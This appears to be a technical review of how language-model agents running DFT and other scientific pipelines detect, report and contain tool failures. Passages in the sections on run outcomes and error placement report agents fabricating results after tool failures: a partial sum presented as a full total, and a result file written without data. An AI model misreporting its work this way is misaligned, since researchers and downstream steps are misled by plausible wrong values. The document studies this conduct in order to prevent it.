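# Error Containment in Scientific Pipelines Run by Language-Model Agents

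## How an agent runs a scientific pipeline, and how its tools fail

A scientific pipeline is a series of computations in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Researchers have long automated such work with scripts. Since 2024 they have also begun to hand it to agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action. Dral, Nawaz and Ullah (2026), in *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine*, counted four new agents for computational chemistry in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 40 more by 8 August 2026.

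The model calls tools, which are external programs or services such as a simulation code or a database, instead of doing the physics itself. The orchestrator, which is ordinary software around the model, executes these calls, keeps state and enforces limits. The tools often fail by crashing, hanging, stopping before they reach an answer, or returning a wrong number in the right format. Error containment means noticing such a failure, keeping it from affecting the rest of the study, and then retrying, repairing, resuming or stopping. A system can retry a hopeless calculation without end, or it can accept a bad result and carry on. Reducing one risk increases the other, because stricter checks let fewer bad results through but cause more retries.

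### From a request to a number

Suppose a researcher asks an agent how strongly a water molecule binds to a titanium dioxide surface. *LARA* (2026), which describes an agent for supercomputer work, uses this request as a demonstration, with a structure of 291 atoms. The answer takes three energies and a subtraction:

E(binding) = E(surface with water) − E(surface) − E(water)

The model turns the request into a plan and picks the settings for each calculation. It then writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and its inputs.

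Next, the job has to reach a cluster, a group of shared computers whose scheduler decides when each job runs. In *ChatAtom* (2026), a system for simulating the motion of atoms, one component fills in a batch script from a fixed template, creates a directory on the remote machine, transfers the files and submits the job. The scheduler returns a job identifier, which the system keeps so the user can ask about the job later.

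On the cluster, a density functional theory (DFT) code computes the energy of a molecule or material from quantum mechanics. An exact calculation uses a function of every electron's coordinates, which has 3n variables for n electrons. DFT uses the electron density instead, which depends on only three variables (Yang, 2026, *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation*). However, DFT approximates one part of the electrons' interaction, so even a flawless run has some error.

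The code needs the density to set up the equations that yield the density, so it iterates. It starts from a guess ρ_in, solves the equations to get ρ_out, mixes the two densities into a better guess, and repeats until ‖ρ_out − ρ_in‖ falls below a preset threshold. This is the self-consistent field (SCF) cycle. Geometry relaxation, also called geometry optimisation, adds an outer loop. After each SCF cycle, the code computes the forces on the atoms and moves the atoms towards lower energy, stopping when the forces are small.

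An iterative calculation has converged when its results change by less than a set threshold from one step to the next. The converged state may solve the equations and still be physically wrong, for instance by having the wrong magnetic order.

A run can take hours or days. *TSAgent* (Madhavan, Sweeney and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches for transition states, the highest-energy points along a reaction path. The workflow saves its state, pauses while the jobs run, and restarts once they have ended, successfully or not. A parser, a program that searches the output files for known patterns, then extracts the energies, the forces and the convergence flag. The model is not allowed to read the raw files, because one calculation produces thousands of lines of numbers, which would overflow the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) and raise the risk of invented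 values. The parser returns its number to the model, and the loop moves on to the next energy.

Nearly everything in this chain passes through text files. Most DFT codes are written in older, faster languages such as Fortran, so a workflow exchanges data with them, as Yang describes, by writing input files and parsing output files. An incorrect energy in an output file looks like any other energy value.

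### Sorting the failures

The system notices a loud failure because it produces an error message, an exit code (the number a program returns when it stops) or a timeout. It misses a silent failure, in which the tool appears to succeed but its output is wrong, partial or unconverged. Faults can also be transient or persistent. A plain retry makes sense for a transient fault, which may be gone when the same call is repeated, but not for a persistent one, which returns every time.

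| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Loud** | A node, one of the cluster's computers, dies during the run, and the scheduler reports a failed job. | The input file contains a misspelt keyword, and the code exits with the same error each time. |
| **Silent** | The parser reads a truncated output file, because the code has not finished writing it, and returns an intermediate energy. | The SCF cycle converges to a metallic state for a material that is really a semiconductor, and does so again on every identical run. |

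Failures that raise an error are routine on large clusters. *MPInterfaces* (2016), which presents a tool for screening material interfaces, puts errors from the job queue alone at up to 10%. Silent failures are harder to count, but *MC3D* (Huber, Minotakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare count from a materials database. The team imported 901,210 crystal-structure files, and their program stopped with an exit code on 42,914 of them. On another 135,131 it finished normally, but the chemical formula of the resulting structure did not match the formula in the file. Hydrogen was missing in 41,013 of these cases. The team noticed the mismatches only after the import and then added a check that compares the formulas. Some of the mismatches probably came from the source files rather than the program, but the next step in the pipeline would have received a wrong structure either way.

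Whether a failure is loud or silent depends on the orchestrator as well as the tool. When an SCF cycle runs out of iterations, the code usually prints a warning. The failure is loud if the parser checks for that warning, but silent if the parser just takes the last energy in the file.

The same kind of error can also be transient in one setting and persistent in another. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' file, database and web tools, and in their setup a timeout clears on half of all retries. On a cluster, a job that needs thirty hours but has a twenty-four-hour limit will time out every time it starts from scratch. Truncated output can likewise be transient or persistent. In the table, it comes from reading a file too early, whereas Kaynar and colleagues programmed it to recur on every retry.

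### How a run can end

A run can end in four ways after a fault. In a correct recovery, the agent obtains the right result, perhaps by another route. In an honest failure, it reports that it could not obtain the result. In a fabrication, it asserts a wrong or unsupported result as fact. In a loop, it repeats the same futile step until an outside limit stops it.

An agent can fabricate a result without intending to deceive. In one run by Kaynar and colleagues, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them correctly but reported the total, 32,000 dollars, as the revenue across all rows, when the true figure was 48,750. Reporting a failure would have served the user better, since a person or a later step can act on a missing value but has no reason to question a plausible one. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents mostly report a tool failure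 when they are notified of it, and fabricate mainly when their input contains no notice of the failure.

Looping needs its own category in scientific work. Kaynar and colleagues grade only three outcomes and count a run without an answer as an honest failure, which can include a loop that reaches their limit of 20 steps. This is reasonable when a step takes seconds, but a loop in which each step is a simulation may use days of computing before it stops.

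### How small failure rates add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, they all succeed about 90% of the time.

Retries can greatly improve a pipeline's success rate, but only for some faults. Suppose each step in a 100-step chain has a 99% chance of success. If every failure is transient and raises an error, and a single retry has the same chance of success, then a step fails for good once in 10,000 times and the whole chain succeeds 99% of the time. But if a fifth of the failures are silent, nothing triggers a retry for those. Then 0.2% of steps still go wrong, and about 18% of runs finish with a wrong value somewhere inside and no error message.

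Real pipelines break the independence assumption partly because their failures share causes. Huber and colleagues left compounds of lanthanides and actinides out of their calculations, partly because the available pseudopotentials for these elements (simplified stand-ins for an atom's inner electrons) often make the computation unstable. In a study of lanthanide compounds, many steps would fail for that one reason. For a given average failure rate, this clustering means that more runs finish without a failure than the formula predicts, but a run that does fail may fail at many steps, and retrying each one separately wastes effort.

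Errors also carry over from one step to the next. A wrong geometry yields a wrong energy, even if the energy calculation itself runs perfectly. But not every failure ruins the final result. A database is still useful without one crystal, whereas the binding energy of water can't be calculated without all three of its terms.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Aitomia, an earlier agent from Dral and colleagues, succeeded on 99.6% of single calculations, 70.9% of tasks that demanded more autonomy, and 45.6% of tasks that demanded still more. If compounding errors were the only cause, a task would have to involve about 86 calculations in a row for the success rate to fall from 99.6% to 70.9%. The more autonomous tasks probably also required harder decisions, where the agent's own choices can go wrong as well as its tools.

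### From expert rules to agents

Error containment in scientific pipelines predates language-model agents. Materials scientists wrote workflow managers when they wanted to run thousands of DFT calculations at a time, too many to set up, watch and resubmit by hand. *AiiDA* (2015) introduced a workflow manager of the same name, with a background process that submits calculations, tracks their state and reports errors. FireWorks keeps a graph of dependent jobs on a central server, and workers fetch jobs from there. FireWorks can also detect and rerun failed jobs, as the *MolSSI and BioExcel Workflow Workshop 2018 Report* (2019) describes. Custodian, a companion package, watches a single run and corrects errors it recognises.

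Experts wrote the corrections as handlers, small routines that each match a known error to a prepared remedy. According to *Workflows in AiiDA* (2020), most workflow systems with such error handling worked with only one DFT code, whereas AiiDA accepts any code through plugins. *Making atomistic materials calculations accessible with the AiiDAlab Quantum ESPRESSO app* (2025) reports that AiiDA's handlers can now resume a calculation that hit its time limit from its last structure and charge density, without any action by the user.

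Huber and colleagues ran automated geometry relaxations on 38,739 crystal structures, and their results provide a baseline for judging an agent. 67.4% of the relaxations finished at the first attempt, and error handlers, with up to five restarts, raised the total to 85.5%. Most of the errors were failures to converge, and the team expects that large further gains will also require better algorithms inside the DFT code. An agent that only adjusts settings from outside the code may face the same limit.

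An agent can read an error message for which nobody wrote a rule and propose a response, but it can also misread the message. A rule-based handler does nothing when no rule matches, so the failure stays visible, whereas a model nearly always proposes something. Dral and colleagues observe that agents react to failed jobs faster than people do, often by rerunning them with different settings, which adds to the demand for computing. Some designers therefore restrict the model's role. *AutoDFT* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves job submission and the final extraction of results to fixed rules, and uses the model for planning, diagnosis and judging whether a result is plausible.

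### Why simulations are harder than web services

Much of software engineers' long experience with unreliable tools comes from web services, where a request usually takes less than a second, uses almost no resources to repeat and returns a status code when it fails. A simulation has none of these properties. Yang and colleagues report that a single DFT job can run for more than 10 hours even on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). They point out that the usual agent loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, is designed for much quicker feedback.

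Second attempts are expensive. When Yang and colleagues added model-driven repair to a fixed plan, average computing per task rose from 12.4 to 22.2 GPU-hours, which added about 20 dollars at their prices. The model's output for such a task cost roughly ten cents. Each new attempt may also have to wait in the cluster's queue. The agent in *LARA* avoids some of this waiting with dry runs, trial runs that show a job's memory needs before submission.

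Errors in the results are also hard to see. The binding energy of water is a small difference between large totals. If one of the three calculations converges less tightly than the others, the answer shifts but still looks plausible. Madhavan and colleagues note that many failures in transition-state searches pass the numerical convergence tests and are found only by inspecting the positions of the atoms or computing their vibrations. A true transition state has exactly one imaginary vibrational frequency, and checking this takes another calculation. Their agent reports success only after this check passes.

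Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, warn that an error in a model's written decision can lead to an invalid calculation or carry over into an expensive simulation or a physical experiment. For example, a wrong binding energy could lead a laboratory to make the wrong catalyst.

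## Catching a crash and reporting it to the model

A wrapper is the part of the orchestrator that starts an external program, waits for it to end and turns the outcome into a reply for the model. If the wrapper handles a crash badly, the crash can stop the whole agent, or the wrapper can report it to the model as an ordinary result.

### Starting a program and reading how it ended

The wrapper first validates the arguments, because rejecting a bad input takes a fraction of a second, while finding the error by running the simulation may take hours in a queue. A schema, a formal description of the inputs a tool accepts, catches missing fields and wrong types. Other checks use chemical knowledge and can reject, for instance, a structure with two atoms 0.1 ångström apart, or a singlet spin state for a molecule with an odd number of electrons. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026)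 describes an agent that runs optimisation campaigns on simulations and laboratory robots. Its link to a flow-chemistry robot compares the planned conditions with the limits that the live machine reports, and rejects a request that exceeds them.

The wrapper then starts the code as a separate process in a new, empty directory, so that an old output file cannot be mistaken for a new one. When the process ends, the operating system reports an exit code or, if a signal stopped the process, the signal's number. Exit code 0 means success by convention. Signal 11 is a segmentation fault, which means the program tried to access memory it was not allowed to use, and signal 9 is a forced kill. Shells usually add 128 to the signal number, so these two appear in log files as 139 and 137. The wrapper also saves both standard output and standard error. Many simulation codes print their error messages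 to standard output, whereas system libraries and parallel job launchers tend to use standard error. For a job on a cluster, the wrapper asks the scheduler for the exit code and the signal.

Exit codes and signal numbers rarely identify the cause of a crash. Signal 9 often means that memory ran out, but a scheduler may send the same signal to a job that exceeds its time limit. Some programs exit with 0 even though the SCF cycle ran out of iterations. The wrapper therefore combines the exit code, the last lines of standard output and standard error, and the parser's convergence flag. If these don't identify the cause, the wrapper should label it unknown.

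A successful result also has to belong to the right request. Möller and colleagues connected their agent to a platform that measures the contact angle of liquids. The platform returns the results of all experiments through one channel, without identifiers. Their wrapper runs the experiments one at a time and checks that the returned formulation matches the submitted one before releasing the measurement.

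### Why an exception handler is not enough

Programmers usually guard a risky call with an exception handler, a block of code that runs when the call raises an error. The handler runs in the same process as the call, so it can't run if that process ends. Many Python tools load compiled libraries into their own process. If such a library causes a segmentation fault, the operating system normally ends the process, and the Python interpreter, the handler and anything the agent kept in memory are lost.

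A shortage of memory can end the process just as abruptly. When a Linux machine runs out of memory, the kernel picks a process and sends it signal 9, which no program can catch. If the agent and the simulation share a machine, the kernel may kill the agent instead. A container, an isolated environment with its own files and resource limits, can confine the kill to the simulation.

A hung parallel job raises no error for a handler to catch. DFT codes often run as dozens of processes that exchange messages, and if one process waits for a message that never arrives, the others eventually wait as well. Only a timeout enforced from outside the job can end it, and choosing the time limit for a long job is a separate problem. The wrapper also has to stop the whole group of processes, because killing only the launcher can leave workers occupying the processors.

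When the code runs in a separate process, the wrapper can observe each of these events as either a signal number or a timeout. Möller and colleagues, who screen molecules with the quantum-chemistry package PySCF, evaluate independent candidates in isolated GPU processes so that a crash on one does not stop the others. Their optimiser runs as a service in its own container, separate from the agent. Isolation adds start-up time and requires data to be passed through files or messages. This overhead is negligible for a calculation that lasts an hour, but noticeable for a function that an agent calls thousands of times.

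### What the model should receive

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server offers tools and a client passes the model's calls to them. The protocol's *Tools* specification (2026) defines two kinds of error. A protocol error reports a problem with the request itself, such as an unknown tool. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with the flag isError set to true, and clients should show it to the model so that it can correct the call. According to the *Errors* page of the protocol's software kit, the model never sees a protocol error, so a wrapper should report a crashed simulation through isError. The protocol's maintainers accepted the same reasoning for invalid tool arguments. The current specification follows a change proposal, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, which moved them out of the protocol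 errors.

The flag is a single bit, which shows the model that the call failed but not why, or whether retrying makes sense. Mehan's audit of MCP servers, *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026), found that typed fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a repair, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026). The audit points to older protocols that separate what a program reads from what a person reads. HTTP Problem Details, for example, pairs a machine-readable error type with a prose explanation, and warns client programs not to extract information from the prose.

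The optimisation service of Möller and colleagues makes this separation for a scientific tool. For failures its developers anticipated, it returns an error with a stable code, a readable message and recovery guidance, including whether the request is safe to retry. The orchestrator can act on the code without interpreting text, and the model can use the message and guidance. The service also returns such an error when it cannot do what the user asked. For example, one of its two optimisation engines cannot encode the chemical similarity of molecules. If a user insists on that engine for a campaign that needs the encoding, the service returns an error rather than treating the molecules as unrelated labels and continuing with a worse search.

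Whether a retry is safe depends on what the first attempt may have done. If the connection drops while the wrapper is submitting a job to a cluster, the job may already be in the queue, in which case a second submission would run it twice. OpenAI advises developers to check the outcome before running such a function again. Möller and colleagues instead made three of their service's actions idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect. For instance, a request to pause a campaign counts as a success if the campaign is already paused.

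The guidance in an error message has to name something the agent can do. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Of these, 949 suggested a next step, and half of those steps depended on information about the caller that the server had no way to get, such as whether the caller had a terminal. Xu and Wu then broke tool calls in 168 scenarios and let five OpenAI models continue after seeing different error texts, with only the task's tools available to them.

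When a login had expired, the models recovered in 82% of runs if the error message gave only the cause. Adding an instruction to run a terminal command cut this to 45%, even though a login tool was available, and the recovery rate of the largest model, GPT-6 Astra, fell from 75% to 6%. With an instruction that named the login tool, the models recovered in 84% of runs. When they hit a rate limit, they recovered in 6% of runs after the message "Wait before retrying.", and naming the call to repeat raised this to 88%. They recovered in 59% of runs after the uninformative message "Operation failed." but in only 5% after an accurate statement of the cause, probably because agents that did not know about the limit just tried again. Retrying worked because Xu and Wu enforced no waiting time.

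The wording made almost no difference when the error was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field. So for a simulation tool, the wording matters most when the cause lies in the cluster or the account. An agent that cannot edit the batch script cannot act on "Increase the memory in your batch script", but it can act on "Call relax again with nodes = 2" if the tool has that argument. The message can be short because the wrapper can keep the full output on disk and give the model a path and the few lines that matter.

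### Error handlers in three agent frameworks

Frameworks for building agents come with handlers that turn an exception into a message for the model. They differ mainly in their defaults.

| Framework | Does the developer have to add the handler? | What the model receives after an exception | How the run can stop instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Yes | The text that the developer's function returns | The function returns nothing, and the exception continues upwards |
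| Google's ADK | Yes | Guidance to reflect on the error and correct the call | The Python version raises the original error once its retries run out |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | A standard message, unless the developer supplies a function | The developer passes None in place of the function |

LangChain keeps the raw exception text from the model unless the developer includes it, because the text may contain sensitive details. It recommends giving the exception type instead. A bare type such as "RuntimeError" gives the model little information about the failure, so the developer of a simulation tool has to write a better message. LangChain's *ToolErrorMiddleware* handles only errors during execution. According to its reference page, another component catches invalid arguments earlier and reports them to the model. A separate add-on handles retries and by default turns the last failure into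 a message. Developers who want to handle that failure with their own error function have to change this setting.

Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK* allows three retries per tool by default. When they run out, the Go version tells the model to stop using the tool, while the Python version raises the error. By default, the plugin reacts only to exceptions, so a wrapper that returns a structured error, such as a status field set to "error", bypasses the retry limit unless the developer adds a method that recognises the field.

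Woo and colleagues report that the default error message in the OpenAI Agents SDK begins "An error occurred while running the tool". According to the SDK's documentation on GitHub, this default doesn't cover tool objects that developers construct by hand, so they must handle errors inside the tool's own function.

All three handlers catch only exceptions, so none can report a segmentation fault that kills the process it runs in. They are useful on top of process isolation but cannot replace it. Woo and colleagues searched in October 2026 for controlled evaluations of these handlers and found none.

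### The same failure text in a different place

Woo and colleagues asked whether it matters where in the conversation a failure appears. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their first study used 60 invented scenarios with six read-only tools, such as a parcel tracker. Each scenario ended in an error. The correct action was to repeat the call if the error was transient, correct the call if changing a value would fix it, and stop and tell the user if the model could not fix it.

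The error either stayed in the tool's message, or the failed call was deleted from the history and the error moved into a note at the end of the user's message. Each version came with or without one sentence of guidance, for example that the failure is temporary and a retry should succeed. The table shows the share of correct actions for three of the models.

| Model | Correct action | Tool message | Tool message with guidance | Note | Note with guidance |
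|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Repeat | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Stop | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Repeat | 32% | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Repeat | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stop | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Most models behaved like the two Qwen models and gave up too early when the error stayed in the tool message. Llama-3.1-8B instead kept trying too long. With the note, it called the same failing tool until the turn limit in 55 of 60 hopeless cases, and adding "Do not call any tool again." changed nothing. Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the failed call stayed in the history and a new user message followed it.

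The second study tested that arrangement, which leaves the failure intact and adds a note with guidance in a new user message after it. On new scenarios it beat the version with the deleted call by 3.9 points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones, but nearly all of the gain came from the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the untouched tool message, 2% with the deleted call and 100% with the new arrangement. When tested at 30 places in real coding sessions, the new arrangement led to the correct action 34 percentage points more often than the untouched message did. This test used one model from each size group.

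In the third study, Woo and colleagues built the arrangement into the software that runs the models, using fixed rules to recognise and classify errors. Success after explicit errors on the ToolMaze benchmark rose by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. They measured no effect on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. They also gave a coding agent a data service that always refused access. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent wrote a result file in 5 of 12 runs, fabricating the contents because it had received no data.

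On ToolMaze, success was another 17 to 19 points higher when the tool side had the exact type of each fault and put the matching guidance in the plain tool message, although the first two studies had found this placement weaker. The fixed rules used the error text alone and gave the right guidance for only 30% of the explicit errors. A wrapper around a simulation code has the exit code, the signal and the output files, so it can often classify a failure better than software that has only the message.

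The evidence comes only from open, fairly small models, and the first two studies used mostly invented tasks. Because the guidance told the models what to do, the scores measure how well they followed instructions more than how well they diagnosed errors. Restating an error in a user message also gives text from a tool more authority, which an attacker could exploit by hiding instructions in the error.

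### A crash that turns into a value

A handler can also hide a failure completely. Programmers often write a handler that catches every error and returns an empty or default value, because this keeps the program running. Here is such a wrapper for a geometry relaxation:

```
function relax(structure, settings):
    try:
        result = dft_library.relax(structure, settings)
        return {energy: result.energy, structure: result.structure}
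    catch any error:
        return {energy: 0.0, structure: structure}
```

After an error, this wrapper returns the unrelaxed input as if it were the relaxed structure. An energy of exactly zero might be noticed, but the structure has the right formula and sensible distances between atoms, and the next calculation will run on it without trouble. Empty lists can be just as misleading. A stable molecule has no imaginary vibrational frequencies, so if a frequency calculation crashes and its wrapper returns an empty list of them, the molecule passes as stable. The wrapper above also never checks for convergence, and a segmentation fault in the library would kill the process before the error handler could run.

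A better version keeps the code in its own process and has no default value to fall back on:

```
function relax(structure, settings):
    problem = check(structure, settings)
    if problem exists:
        return failure("INVALID_INPUT", problem)

    folder = new_empty_folder()
    write_input(folder, structure, settings)
    run = start_process("dft_code", folder, memory_limit)
    wait(run, time_limit)

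    if run is still active:
        stop_process_group(run)
        return failure("TIMED_OUT", last_lines(folder))
    if run.signal exists or run.exit_code is not 0:
        return failure(classify(run, folder), last_lines(folder))

    result = parse(folder)
    if result.energy or result.structure is missing:
        return failure("INCOMPLETE_OUTPUT", last_lines(folder))
    if not result.converged:
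        return failure("NOT_CONVERGED", last_lines(folder))
    return success(result.energy, result.structure, folder)
```

`classify` returns codes such as "OUT_OF_MEMORY", "SEGMENTATION_FAULT" or, when there is little evidence, "UNKNOWN". The function `failure` sets `isError` to true and looks up, for each code, a readable message, a next step the agent can carry out, and whether repeating the call is safe. If the wrapper has a bug, the exception should reach the orchestrator's log as well as the model. The wrapper still accepts a converged but wrong energy, which only a check on the physics can find.

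### Prebuilt tools or scripts written by the model

An agent can call a wrapper like this one as a fixed tool, or it can write its own script for each task and run it. Lee, Jourdain and colleagues (2026) argue for fixed tools in *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis*. Their system analyses simulation data in ParaView, a visualisation program, and the model chooses from 38 prepared tools. An expert also wrote a short ontology that links each phenomenon to the quantities that reveal it and the tools that compute those quantities.

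The argument for fixed tools starts from errors that other researchers found in model-written scripts. Some scripts call functions that do not exist or use the wrong processing modules, which cannot happen when the model only picks from a list of working tools. Scripts also omit parameters, which a tool can fill with defaults. The model can still choose the wrong analysis, though the ontology makes this less likely. Fixed tools also prevent some silent failures. One fluid-dynamics code stores skin friction as Cf, while another stores the related wall shear stress as wallShearStress. A script that works on data from the first code can return an empty result on data from the second without any error, whereas a tool can look up the right name.

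Lee and colleagues base this argument on their system's design and did not compare the system with generated scripts. Their own demonstration shows that a fixed tool can fail in the same way. The model asked for a field called "Pressure", which was named "p" in the data, and the tool returned nothing. A change in a new version of ParaView also broke one of the tools until the team updated it. Fixed tools therefore need the same input checks and explicit errors as any other wrapper, as well as ongoing maintenance.

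The model still has to interpret the results that tools return. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, the ontology did not change which tools the model chose. But on 34 questions about what a result meant, accuracy rose from 41% to 91% when the model received the one relevant fact, and only to 56% when it received the whole ontology. Without help, the model mistook both laminar and separated flow for turbulent flow, although the tools had computed the numbers correctly. Returning a short explanation with each number may therefore prevent errors that exit codes don't reveal, though this evidence comes from a single, older model.

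Fixed tools also limit the agent to what someone has built a tool for, and a long loop of separate calls gives the model many chances to make a mistake. Möller and colleagues compared both approaches on an artificial optimisation problem, scored from 0 to 1, with a budget of 60 evaluations. An agent that called the optimisation service step by step scored 0.32, one that wrote its own optimiser scored 0.41, and one that wrote a script to call the validated service scored 0.56. Each figure is the mean of only three runs, but the ranking suggests a compromise in which the model writes the loop and validated tools do the calculations inside it. The script then needs its own separate process and structured error report.

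## Watching jobs that run for hours

A program gives a return code only when it ends, so if a ten-hour calculation goes wrong in its first hour, an orchestrator that waits for the code wastes the other nine. While the program runs, the orchestrator can check whether the process exists and whether the hardware is busy, but neither shows that the calculation is getting closer to an answer, which it can check separately.

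### Alive, busy or getting closer

The scheduler's list of running jobs makes it easy to check that a process exists. This check reveals a crash within minutes but misses a hang, because a parallel job stays on the list even when its processes are stuck waiting for each other.

Hardware load reveals some hangs, but even a waiting processor can show full load because many parallel libraries check for new messages in a tight loop. A calculation can also keep the hardware busy without making progress. An SCF cycle whose density swings between two states uses as much power as one that converges. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a relaxation that restarted endlessly while its GPU looked busy.

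Published figures often cover only one of these signals. *AgenticMM* (2026), which describes a team of agents for DFT calculations, reports that jobs occupied 83% of the GPU slots and 87% of the CPU slots over a 30.8-hour period, but notes that this does not measure processor load. *Athanor* (2026), whose agents run experiments on training language models, reports that the GPUs were computing for about 75% of the available hours, which does measure load. Neither figure shows whether any job was getting closer to its result.

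To measure progress, the monitor has to track a quantity that the calculation is driving towards a target. In an SCF cycle this is the change in density or energy between iterations, and in a geometry relaxation it is the largest force on any atom. A vibrational calculation works through a known number of atomic displacements, so the monitor can count how many are finished.

Molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms over time, has no such target, so the monitor has to check whether the averages have settled. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-MD*, simulated how clay loses water as the air becomes drier. They ran each simulation in segments and examined the last million steps after every segment. The standard deviation of the total water content had to be at most 3% of its mean, and they also checked for trends in the water content and in the spacing of the clay sheets.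 A slow enough drift would look flat over a million steps, and Wang and colleagues treat these tests as working criteria, not proof of equilibrium.

The monitor also depends on an up-to-date log. In one campaign by Möller and colleagues, the progress messages stopped after four lines although the run was healthy. Their evaluation code had redirected all printed output into a memory buffer, including the progress messages from another thread. A log that stops updating is therefore a reason to investigate before killing the job.

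### AutoDFT's two-level monitor

If a language model read a job's log every few minutes, it would use tokens each time and usually find nothing new. In *Athanor*, the median agent turn lasts 4 seconds and a reinforcement-learning job takes 1.6 hours. The agent submits a job and then uses no tokens until a result wakes it. Möller and colleagues use a background program that filters the output and wakes the agent when something relevant happens, even if the job is still running.

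AutoDFT, the system of Yang and colleagues, combines fixed rules with occasional readings by a model. It runs VASP, a widely used DFT code whose convergence log records each electronic step (one iteration of the SCF cycle) and each ionic step (one move of the atoms). Every ten minutes, a program applies these rules to the log:

| Rule | Fires when | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic non-convergence | Each of the last three ionic steps took at least 60 electronic steps | The SCF cycle keeps running out of iterations |
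| Energy oscillation | Over the last 10 ionic steps, the energy change switched sign at least 5 times, and the energy either did not fall overall or had a net change smaller than the average single change | The atoms jump back and forth |
| Stagnating forces | In at least 16 of the last 20 ionic steps, the energy changed by less than 0.0001 eV, while the largest force is still above its target | The relaxation is stuck |
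| Extreme forces | The largest force exceeds 100 eV/Å | Some atoms are much too close together |
| Positive energy | The latest total energy is positive after the first three ionic steps | The geometry or the settings are wrong |

The program also searches VASP's main output file for 16 kinds of known error, such as a lack of memory.

Most of these rules need evidence from several steps, since a single bad step is often harmless. For example, an SCF cycle may run out of iterations early in a relaxation, when the atoms are still far from their final positions, but later cycles may converge easily. The extreme-force rule needs only one step because its threshold is thousands of times higher than a typical force convergence target of about 0.02 eV/Å.

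Because the thresholds are set in steps, the rules react slowly to large jobs. If an electronic step takes one minute, the non-convergence rule can't fire for the first three hours. If an ionic step takes 20 minutes, the 20 steps behind the stagnation rule cover almost seven hours.

AutoDFT calls the model when a rule fires, and otherwise after every fifth check (every 50 minutes). The model receives the last 30 lines of the convergence log, a summary of the main output, the job's settings and the physical context. It returns its reasoning and one of three verdicts ("continue", "converged" or "terminate"). The prompt also lists a fourth verdict, "intervene", and includes an instruction to prefer conservative actions. After "terminate", a separate agent tries to repair the calculation.

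Yang and colleagues want the model to notice gradual problems that no rule covers, such as a drift towards the wrong magnetic state or a slow loss of symmetry. If each ionic step takes 14 electronic steps, thirty lines cover about two ionic steps, so the model can recognise a drift only if the summary includes the earlier history.

Yang and colleagues report that a typical relaxation involves about 50 rule checks and only 1 to 4 model calls. These numbers don't quite fit the stated schedule, under which 50 checks would lead to 10 calls. Their benchmark had even fewer monitoring calls to the model, averaging 0.0 to 0.3 per task, depending on the model. With GPT-5.2, a task took 44 hours on a single GPU, long enough for about 50 scheduled calls.

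The benchmark is therefore weak evidence for the model's skill as a monitor. The repair agent ran more often than the monitoring model, so most failed jobs probably crashed, hit a time limit or triggered a rule that didn't involve the model. AutoDFT saved GPU time with two of its three models, and Yang and colleagues attribute part of that saving to early stopping, but the systems they compared also differed in planning and repair.

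The verdict "converged" is risky because a model could use it to end a job too early. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which ordinary code compares the numbers with the convergence threshold before the model sees them and rejects any proposal from the model that would reduce the computation required. AutoDFT's rules also look for VASP's message that it has reached the required accuracy. An orchestrator could require this message before accepting the model's verdict.

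### A correct alarm and a false one

Here are two invented relaxations, with energies in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) relative to the first step:

| Ionic step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | −100 | +80 | −110 | +100 | −90 | +90 | −100 | +80 | −60 |
| Run B | 0 | −8 | 0 | −7 | −1 | −6 | −2 | −5 | −3 | −4 |

In run A, the energy changes by −100, +180, −190, +210, −190, +180, −190, +180 and −140 meV. The sign switches eight times, more than the five switches the oscillation rule requires. The net change is −60 meV, much smaller than the average size of a change, 173 meV, so the rule fires. This is correct because the swings are as large at the end as at the start. The atoms are probably overshooting the minimum each time, and a smaller step might help.

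In run B, the changes are −8, +8, −7, +6, −5, +4, −3, +2 and −1 meV. The sign again switches eight times. The net change of −4 meV is smaller in magnitude than the average magnitude of the changes, 4.9 meV, so the rule fires here too. But the swings are shrinking steadily, and the relaxation will probably finish if the job keeps running.

The rule can't distinguish the two runs because it doesn't take the order of the changes into account. One remedy is to divide the average size of the last four changes by that of the first four. The ratio is about 1.0 for run A and 0.3 for run B, so a monitor could ignore oscillations with a ratio below, say, 0.5. The stagnation rule can also give false alarms, because a molecule sliding slowly across a flat surface may lose only 0.05 meV per step and still be moving towards a better position.

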